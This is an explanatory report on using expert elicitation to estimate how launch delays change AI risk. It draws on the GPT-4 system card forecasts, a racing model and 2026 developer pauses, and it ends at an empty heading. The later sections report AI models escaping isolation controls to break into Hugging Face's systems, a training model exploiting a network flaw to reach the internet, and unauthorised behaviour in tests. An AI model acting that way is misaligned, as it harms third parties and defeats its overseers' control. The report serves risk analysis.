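# Expert elicitation of how launch delays and other mitigations change AI risk

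## What expert elicitation is and why a launch delay calls for it

Structured expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting and combining selected experts' estimates of probabilities or quantities, including their uncertainty. Nuclear regulators, food-safety agencies and health economists use it when the available measurements can't settle a question. Researchers now apply it to AI as well, and it could help a company decide when to launch a new model. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that a developer could ask experts how much delays of different lengths would reduce the probability of particular risks. This suggestion builds on what OpenAI did before launching its language model GPT-4, when it consulted professional forecasters.

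In a launch delay, a developer that could launch a finished model now waits for a stated time, such as six months, before making it available. A delay is one kind of mitigation, which is an action meant to lower a risk, though it can fail or make things worse. Other mitigations include staged access, where a few users get the model before everyone else, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests.

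A launch delay can affect both safety risk and competitive risk. Safety risk is the risk of serious harm from a model's misuse, failure or loss of control, and six more months of testing might uncover a flaw that would have caused such harm. Competitive risk is the risk that rivalry among developers speeds up AI or lowers safety standards. A launch can prompt rivals to release similar models or investors to put more money into the field, and Koessler and Schuett count the pressure to cut corners on safety among the particularly important sources of catastrophic risk. A delay might ease that pressure, but it might also give a less careful rival the lead. The developer therefore needs to estimate how a delay would change each kind of risk, allowing for either an increase or a decrease.

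### Two ways to state a change in risk

Any such estimate starts from the baseline risk, which is the probability of the harm without the mitigation. Suppose the probability of a serious incident in the year after the decision is 2% if the developer launches now and 1% if it waits. The absolute change is −1 percentage point, and the relative change is −50%. If *p*₀ is the baseline risk and *p*₁ is the risk with the delay, the absolute change is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the relative change is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₀. Both are negative when the delay lowers the risk. If the delay instead raised the risk from 2% to 3%, the changes would be +1 percentage point and +50%.

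A decision-maker needs both figures. A fall from 0.02% to 0.01% is also a halving, but it is only a hundredth of a percentage point, and a developer would presumably give up much less revenue for it. Conversely, a fall of one point could be half of a 2% risk or a twentieth of a 20% risk. In everyday language, "a 1% reduction" from a baseline of 2% could mean a fall to 1% or to 1.98%. If two panellists read the phrase differently, their answers will differ by a factor of fifty even when they agree on how far the risk falls.

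### Why past launches cannot supply the numbers

A medical researcher can test whether a drug halves a risk by giving it to some patients, withholding it from others and comparing the outcomes. Developers cannot test launch delays this way because there are too few launches. Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would take about 2,300 launches with the delay and as many without it, far more than any developer has had. Even twenty launches without a serious incident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about 14% per launch.

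Those calculations are also optimistic, because they treat launches as repetitions of the same event. Each new model differs from the last in its capabilities and safeguards, and it faces different rivals. An uneventful launch of a weak model is therefore poor evidence about how the launch of a strong one will go. There is no frequency to count for the worst harms, such as the events Koessler and Schuett consider, which are on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

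Even a long record would only let an observer compare this launch with other launches. It would not show how the same launch would have gone on a different date. If the developer waits and nothing goes wrong, for example, nobody learns whether an immediate launch would have gone wrong.

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy was considering burying highly radioactive waste and had to predict how a single repository would perform over thousands of years. In *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) wrote the rules that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would apply to expert judgment in that case. Applicants were to use it only after thoroughly considering other ways of getting the information and finding them impractical. Kotra, Lee and colleagues also worried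 that applicants would use it as an excuse not to collect data. The European Food Safety Authority takes the same position in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), which gives priority to suitable data and, where the data are weak or diverse, has experts consult them when making judgments.

That order of preference carries over to a launch delay. A developer can test its model for dangerous capabilities, and it can look up incidents with earlier models or how quickly rivals responded to earlier launches. An elicitation that ignored this material would be a bad one. But the material doesn't show what effect waiting six months with this model would have, and the case for asking experts about that is very strong. In the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), Xing and Morrow name the usual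 grounds for turning to expert judgment: the data are sparse or do not apply, the uncertainty is great, or the issue is too complex to model accurately. All three apply to a launch delay. A developer also cannot put off the decision until the evidence is conclusive, because holding the model back in the meantime is itself a delay. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010) recommends formal elicitation as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

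### From opinions to a procedure

In the familiar, informal alternative, a chief executive asks three colleagues whether a delay would make the launch safer, and they answer that it would probably help somewhat. Each may be thinking of a different harm over a different period, and "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. If they discuss the question, the most senior or most talkative of them may determine the answer, and a year later no one can reconstruct what they thought or why.

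In a structured elicitation, the organiser first writes down the question, specifying the harm, the period and the two options. Each expert then gives a best estimate and a plausible range, such as 2% with a range of 0.5% to 6%. The organiser also fixes a rule for combining the answers, such as taking the median, before seeing any of them. Kotra and colleagues define the process as formal, highly structured and well documented. They say it usually involves a specialist in statistics and decision analysis, who designs the exercise and trains the other experts to express their beliefs as probabilities.

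The results of an elicitation are still beliefs. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) defines elicitation as a quantitative process to capture experts' beliefs, and Xing and Morrow similarly describe the aim as representing "the center, body, and range" of a technical community's views. If the whole community is wrong about launch delays, even a perfectly run elicitation will reproduce the error. The advantage over the chief executive's conversation is that the organiser can show what each person was asked and how far they disagreed.

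### The Delphi panel

In a Delphi panel, the best-known form of structured elicitation, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The method was developed at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, the RAND researchers Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds, the highest answer was a little more than twice the lowest.

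The dates are slightly unclear. According to heise online, the report is from November 1951, but Dalkey (1969) wrote in *The Delphi Method* that he and Helmer introduced repeated rounds with controlled feedback in 1953. The military work stayed secret for a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

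As with the launch question, nobody could check the answer to the bombing question. The experts' answers had moved much closer together, but this does not show that they were accurate. Dalkey (1967) conceded in *Delphi* that where confirmation is impossible, all one can say is that opinions converge.

Dalkey argued for the method by pointing to the weaknesses of committees. Psychologists had found that the person who talks most tends to sway a group, whether or not that person knows the subject. Much of what people say in meetings is irrelevant, and pressure to agree encourages compromise. Anonymous answers reduce the influence of the most talkative person, and the organiser's summary filters out some of the irrelevant talk. Reporting a median removes the need for unanimity, so Dalkey considered a spread of opinions in the final round normal. For a launch delay, the spread is itself useful,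 since a panel split between "helps a lot" and "backfires" gives a developer different advice from a panel united on "no effect", even if the medians are the same.

RAND tested the idea in 1968 on 14 groups of students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions of the kind an almanac can settle. Dalkey reported that, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. It is less clear that the feedback caused the improvement. In an earlier RAND exercise, 23 people went through a round of feedback while 11 others answered the same questions a second time without being reminded of their first answers. The second group did just as well, so a good part of the benefit may come from thinking about the questions twice. Almanac questions are also very different from questions about how a delay affects a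 rare catastrophe. These experiments therefore support the procedure as a way of pooling partial knowledge, but provide little evidence about cases where hardly any knowledge exists.

RAND, which invented Delphi, also published an early, harsh critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaire techniques to replace it. Delphi stayed in use, partly because it changed. Later protocols added explicit ranges of uncertainty and more formal rules for combining answers. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), these protocols are now standard in high-stakes fields. Researchers have recently applied Delphi to AI risk too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), and *Prioritization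 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts.

### Two kinds of expert

The experts on such a panel can be domain experts or superforecasters. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, which for a launch delay might be computer security, the biology of dangerous pathogens or the business strategy of AI companies. Superforecasters are chosen for their measured record of accurate forecasts on any subject.

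Sources differ on which experts to prefer. Organisers often pick domain experts by their years of experience, their own rating of themselves or their colleagues' recommendation. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study from natural resource management, cites research from many fields that found no relation between those attributes and how well people judged under uncertainty. That favours choosing people with a record of good judgement, and Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to bring in outside forecasters with a strong record, such as the group Samotsvety. The health-care guidance in *Reference Case Methods* instead leans towards people with substantive knowledge of the quantity in question over people trained in probability and statistics.

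Neither a forecasting record nor domain expertise fully qualifies someone to estimate how a launch delay changes AI risk. Forecasters build their records on questions that resolve soon enough to score, and questions about rare harms from AI usually don't. A domain expert may know exactly how an attacker would misuse a model but have no practice in telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk. It seems sensible to ask both groups, and to check whether they disagree before combining their answers.

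### What the panel has to deliver

Any panel asked about a mitigation should give the decision-maker the risk without the mitigation, the risk with it, and the uncertainty about the difference. The first two give the absolute and relative change in risk. The third is easy to leave out because the ranges around the first two seem to contain it already.

Separate estimates of the risk with and without a delay don't show whether an expert thinks the delay would help. Suppose one expert puts the baseline risk anywhere between 1% and 10% but is sure that a six-month delay would remove a tenth of it. Her range for the risk with the delay is then 0.9% to 9%. She is certain that the delay would lower the risk, by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, but a reader who saw only the two ranges would conclude that she has no idea, because they overlap almost completely. A second expert could give the same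 two ranges and not know whether the delay would lower the risk or raise it. To tell the two experts apart, the organiser has to ask each of them directly how much the delay would change the risk.

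## The forecasters OpenAI asked about delaying GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, together with the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long document about the model's risks. In one short section, the company reported that it had asked forecasters how a later launch would affect the danger of a race between AI developers.

OpenAI called this danger acceleration risk, which it defined as the risk that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and "accelerated AI timelines", meaning advanced AI arrives sooner. OpenAI thought each of these makes AI more dangerous for society. It had this worry before GPT-4, and a footnote in the card quotes the company's charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) before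 OpenAI did. The card also cites a formal model of racing as background.

### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI asked the forecasters how changing the launch's timing, communication or method of commercialization would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. An indicator is an observable quantity that stands in for a risk nobody can measure directly. One example would be the date a rival releases a comparable model, though OpenAI did not say which indicators it used.

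The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and launching it more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

OpenAI called these people "expert forecasters" and explained in a footnote that it judged their expertise by their measured record in competitive forecasting. That makes them close to superforecasters. Elsewhere in the card, "expert" refers to people with research or experience in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. More than 50 of these outside experts searched GPT-4 for flaws before the launch, while the forecasters predicted how the industry would react. OpenAI reported no estimate from either group on the other's subject.

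### What OpenAI left out

The published result is a direction without a size. Among other things, the card does not include:

- the number of forecasters (agreement among three people is much weaker evidence than agreement among thirty)
- the questions and the indicators
- any probabilities, or the size of any effect
- how far the forecasters disagreed
- the date of the exercise
- whether the exercise was a Delphi panel
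- what they predicted about commercialization, the third feature OpenAI had asked about.

The missing effect size matters most for deciding whether to delay. Suppose the indicator was the probability that a major rival would bring forward its next model. A fall from 60% to either 59% or 20% would count as reducing acceleration, but only the fall to 20% would be a strong reason to give up six months of revenue.

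The result also leaves unclear what "acceleration" covers. OpenAI's definition combines safety standards, norms and timelines, and a delay could affect one without the others. Rivals might release their next models later because GPT-4 came later, but still test them just as hastily. If all the indicators measured speed, the forecasts would contain little information about safety standards. Even a perfect forecast of an indicator would not show how much harm results from a change in it.

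OpenAI may well have had all these details internally. Publicly, it described its approach to forecasting acceleration as "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates. One reason to give the published direction some weight is that a company about to launch a model has no obvious motive to invent a finding that waiting would be better, and OpenAI published this one on the day it launched GPT-4.

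### Six more months, counted from when?

The forecasters considered a "further" six months, so their answer depends on how long OpenAI had already waited. Versions of the card give different figures for this. In an earlier version, which readers quoted in online discussions of the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching GPT-4. In a later version, OpenAI changed this to six months and added a footnote that some of the safety work had begun earlier. The later version also mentions DALLE-3, an image generator released after GPT-4, so OpenAI was still revising the card well after the launch.

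The other dates in the card don't settle the matter. OpenAI wrote that it finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside testers in August 2022. The launch on 14 March 2023 came a little over seven months after early August, which is between the two figures. A further six months' delay would have moved the launch to September 2023. But the forecasters may have answered when OpenAI was planning a different launch date, and their six months would then have covered a different period.

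OpenAI gave acceleration risk as one reason for the time it had already taken before launching GPT-4. It did not say whether the forecasts influenced this, or how much of that time it would have needed for testing anyway. A launch delay means holding back a finished model, and it is hard to say when GPT-4 was finished, because OpenAI kept retraining it after August 2022 to refuse harmful requests and make fewer factual errors. Some of the apparent delay was probably time spent finishing the model.

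### What the wait did for safety

OpenAI reported no forecast of how another six months would change safety risk, but the card contains some evidence on the question. Work to reduce the model's tendency to make things up raised its accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, to about 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. So OpenAI used at least some of the months before launch to make a measurable improvement, though a truthfulness score does not measure the probability of a serious incident.

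Some safety work was also unfinished on the day of the launch. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. It found early versions ineffective at this, but it had not tested the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge those abilities in the launched model. The company also dated its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March, four days before the release. Another six months would have left time for more testing, but might not have lowered the risk by much, since testers may find the most serious flaws first.

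The domain experts could have helped answer that, but OpenAI had not asked them for probabilities. Those who looked at nuclear, chemical and biological weapons found that GPT-4 shortened the research a would-be weapon-maker has to do, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI said their work was not meant to assess how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose. The company therefore published which way a delay would affect competitive risk, but not which way or by how much it would affect safety risk.

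### Demand for rival products abroad

OpenAI also evaluated how GPT-4 would affect international stability and which structural factors intensify acceleration. It concluded that the model was most likely to have an international impact by increasing demand for competitors' products in other countries. For example, people in a country without access to GPT-4 might see what it can do and want a local equivalent, which would give local companies a reason to build one.

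OpenAI also drew up what it called a lengthy list of factors that can speed up AI development. It published four of them: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, existing export control agreements and the transfer of tacit knowledge between scientists (know-how that people pick up by working together rather than from papers). It did not describe how it reached these conclusions or connect them to the forecasts. The factors suggest one way a delay could work, because foreign demand for a rival to GPT-4 can hardly grow before people have seen GPT-4. But most of them are outside a developer's control. A six-month delay would not change a government's innovation policy, except perhaps by removing one reason to expand it.

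### The launch went ahead

OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the further delay. In the card, it partly explained why it did not rely on a quiet launch, saying it had learned from recent releases that quiet communication can have limited effect on acceleration risk, especially when a model has new capabilities that many people can use. The company gave no comparable reason for rejecting the delay, but described the launch more generally as a balance between minimizing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

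The decision to launch did not necessarily contradict the concern about racing, though some readers thought it did. If the forecasters expected a delay to have only a tiny effect, a company that cared a great deal about racing could still reasonably have launched. Without the numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they expected this. The lack of published numbers also weakens OpenAI's position, because the company cannot cite them as evidence that launching did little harm.

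Nobody can now test the forecasters' predictions for a delayed launch. But if the forecasters also predicted the indicators for a launch on the planned date, OpenAI could have compared those predictions with what happened.

### How ChatGPT may have overtaken the question

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after training GPT-4 but before launching it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe the consequences in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time but did not speak for the company's management.

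OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", but its release was a blockbuster. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner presume that OpenAI did not publish safety testing as detailed as GPT-4's because the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, was less advanced than GPT-4 and already widely used by OpenAI's other customers. They argue that ChatGPT's release overshadowed the GPT-4 system card, published four months later. Researchers interested in GPT-4's risks received the card well, but it was less successful as a broader signal that OpenAI was committed to safety.

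ChatGPT fits OpenAI's warning about quiet launches very well, although the company did not name the "recent deployments" it had learned from. Much of the technology behind ChatGPT had been available for some time before the public took notice, which suggests that the product built around a model can matter more than the model. If so, the forecasters' views on commercialization may have been the most useful part of the exercise, but OpenAI published nothing about them.

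The estimated effect of delaying GPT-4 depends on when the forecasters answered. Suppose, as an invented example, that acceleration is measured by the probability that a major rival releases a competing chatbot by the end of 2023. Before ChatGPT's release, a forecaster might have said 50% if GPT-4 launched in March and 30% if it launched in September, so the delay lowered the probability by 20 percentage points. After ChatGPT's release, the same forecaster might have said 95% and 93%. The delay would still have lowered the probability, but by only 2 points, because most of the pressure on rivals would already have come from ChatGPT.

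ChatGPT could also have made a delay more valuable. Rivals and investors were presumably watching OpenAI more closely in March 2023 than six months earlier, and GPT-4 showed them how much better the next generation of models could be. Delaying it might have had a larger effect than before on an indicator such as investment in larger models. Which effect is stronger depends on the indicator. An organiser whose panel had answered before ChatGPT's release on 30 November would have needed to ask the panel again.

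A delay might also have influenced rivals by example. CSET uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that would lose the sender money, political standing or reputation if it failed to follow through. An announced six-month delay would qualify, since launching early would have damaged OpenAI's reputation, and rivals might have taken it more seriously than a document about risks. But rivals would have had to know about the delay to be influenced this way, so the two changes the forecasters favoured may partly work against each other. OpenAI did not say whether it had asked about them together.

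A search found no later OpenAI publications on acceleration forecasts, though the company may have continued the work in private. OpenAI credited four people with the acceleration forecasting for GPT-4: Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. Kokotajlo left in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and went on to publish forecasts of AI progress through his own organisation, the AI Futures Project.

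## How a delay could lower or raise risk

A panel asked about "a delay" could be judging several actions. A developer can withhold a model from the public, stop its own staff using it, or stop training it. It can do any of these alone or with rivals, and it can announce the delay or say nothing. The delay can last a fixed time, like the six months in the GPT-4 forecasts, or until the model passes a test. A company that withholds a model from customers while training its successor has delayed a launch without slowing AI development.

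### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI tried several of these in the second half of 2026. In July, it had tested its models' hacking abilities internally with reduced safeguards, and the models got past the isolation controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence that its models behaved as intended.

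On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks, and restarted the large training run on 28 August. Astra launched on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers was to have its advanced hacking abilities at first.

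Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Beaumont described GPT-6.1 as delayed, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described it as scrapped.

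A second training pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. In the statement, OpenAI accepted that its safety measures slow releases but said they give it more confidence in proceeding.

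All of these pauses differed from the textbook case, in which a developer holds back a finished model for a period fixed in advance. OpenAI seems to have resumed work when it was satisfied with its safeguards, so the length of each pause became clear only afterwards. The company wants to make this practice more formal. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A panel asked about such a delay would have to estimate its length as well as what it would achieve.

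### How a delay could lower risk

The most obvious benefit of a delay is time to find and fix defects. This helps only if the model has serious defects that further testing would reveal, the developer's staff work on those instead of new features, and the fixes hold up outside the tests.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But measuring the effect of the delay would require comparing Astra before and after it, not Astra with Sol. OpenAI credits Astra's good behaviour to several long-running lines of work, some going back to the earliest stage of training,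 so much of the improvement probably predates August. The improvement also may not last from one version to the next. OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope, but found GPT-6.1 lacking in this respect.

A delay can also give defenders time to prepare. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began disclosing them to its maintainers. If the maintainers repair the flaws before attackers have a similar model, the delay will have prevented some attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour those protecting systems. Defenders need either the model or its findings to make full use of this period, so staged access is likely to help them more than a delay that withholds the model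 from everyone. In both cases, the benefit shrinks once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker restrictions.

The third possible benefit is less pressure on rivals to hurry, which the forecasters expected from a later GPT-4 launch. This requires rivals to time their own launches partly by this one and to use the extra time for safety instead of catching up. OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before the launch, so its rivals already knew that such a model was possible. If that knowledge, rather than the launch, makes them hurry, withholding the model does little to reduce the pressure.

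An announced delay could still set an example. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues for this kind of influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. He also admits that the example works better when it comes from the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. There is some recent evidence of imitation. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But admitting a few evaluators costs far less than giving up months of revenue, so a rival that matches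 the promise of access may well not match a delay.

### How a delay could raise risk

Withholding a model from the public does not stop its developer from using it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a debate about whether to keep the most advanced models inside the companies permanently. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

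The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point, because it happened inside a developer, with no customers involved. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it, so the models were running with weaker safeguards than those products had. Employees can also give a model access to internal code and messages, so it could do more harm if it misbehaves. A launch delay increases this risk if it prolongs or expands internal use, the internal safeguards are weaker than the public ones, and nobody outside the developer can see what is happening. Developers can change the last two conditions. OpenAI has since expanded its internal monitoring and given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

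A delay also postpones what a developer learns from real use. Millions of customers will try things that no tester thought of, and a flaw they find in today's model may be easier to fix than the same flaw in a stronger one. This is a reason against a delay only if testing cannot find these flaws and a limited release would not find most of them. The argument seems stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because developers need outsiders to show them how a product would be misused, whereas in 2026 OpenAI learned a good deal about loss of control from models it was still training or testing.

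A delay may cause capability to reach the public in a larger jump. Suppose a developer's models improve by ten points a year on some scale, and it releases one every six months. If it skips a release but keeps training, the public faces a jump of ten points instead of five. Schools, courts and security teams would have had no intermediate model to practise on. The sources Mills spoke to said both companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than their public ones, so the gap may already be large. A delay raises risk in this way only if development continues and people adapt mainly to models they can use rather than to warnings about unreleased ones. A pause in training would limit the jump, although better chips and methods could still produce a sudden catch-up when training resumes.

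The last danger is that a less careful rival takes the lead. According to TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Anthropic, which in February withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, argues that the world ends up less safe if one developer stops while the others race. This is true of a particular delay only if a rival is close enough to overtake during it, the rival is careless enough to do more harm in the lead, and being first matters. A rival's carelessness is hard to check even from inside the industry. OpenAI later said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

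### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about rivals mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

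A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The model's equilibrium is the set of choices from which no team gains by deviating alone. It depends on what the teams know:

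- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

In each case *s* cannot exceed 1. With *μ* = 1, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

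| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is just behind has more reason to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information increases the danger, but in the table, the risk at *e* = 0.5 is lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. A larger *μ* lowers the risk because the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

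The model also shows how extra caution can backfire. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it chooses 0.8 instead, the second team can win by choosing a level just below 0.5. That team then expects a payoff of about 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it lets the leader win, so it cuts its safety and the chance of disaster rises to about 50%. If both teams agreed to full safety and kept to it, the leader would still win and there would be no disaster. But the second team would be tempted to break the agreement, because it could win at just under 0.7. A joint delay therefore needs a way to check that everyone is complying.

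These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for any real race. The model has a single winner and a single moment of danger, so it cannot represent a six-month delay followed by another launch. It does not distinguish releasing an AI system from using it internally. It assumes that one team's safety findings don't help the others, that nobody learns from real use, that teams can't sign enforceable agreements, and that no government regulates them. The model is useful for only one of the paths above, so a panel would have to judge the others without it.

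### The dispute over slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) is the best-known recent argument for the value of extra time. Amodei wrote that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used it to advance alignment (making AI behave as intended), "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

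Amodei wanted developers to slow the growth of capabilities, preferably together, rather than delay launches, and he said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. Developers' pauses have also been much shorter than the year or two he had in mind. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. Even if Amodei is right about what a year or two could achieve, a few weeks might achieve very little, or a lot if the most urgent repairs come first. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is close to a launch delay, but it does not address the dangers of internal use and a larger jump.

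The main objection to a slowdown is that China or another rival would catch up. President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto. Amodei shares part of this worry and argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he combines his plan with support for restrictions on chip exports to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, which suggests that a joint slowdown may be hard to arrange. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the plan to endanger the Western lead.

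Much of this disagreement is about the size of the lead. If the closest careless rival is 18 months behind and keeps its pace, a six-month delay leaves the developer a year ahead, but a two-year delay puts the rival in front. A joint slowdown among American companies would remove the danger of being overtaken by rivals that take part, but not by others. The two sides could agree about the lead and still disagree about how much safety work could be done in a year.

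Neither side appears to have based its claim on a structured elicitation. Amodei did not quantify "greatly", and Trump did not give a probability that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown of a given length.

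## The questions to put to the experts

The question "Would delaying the launch reduce risk?" is too vague to put to a panel, because each panellist may have a different delay and a different harm in mind. If they disagree, the developer can't tell whether they disagree about the effects of a delay or about what the question means.

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* lists sensitivity to ambiguous questions among the standard criticisms of Delphi and similar methods. According to *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, the experts in an elicitation on two flame retardants thought that misunderstood questions might have influenced the answers. They also had different ideas of what counts as a policy action, and the word "delay" is open to the same kind of disagreement.

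### Repairing the question

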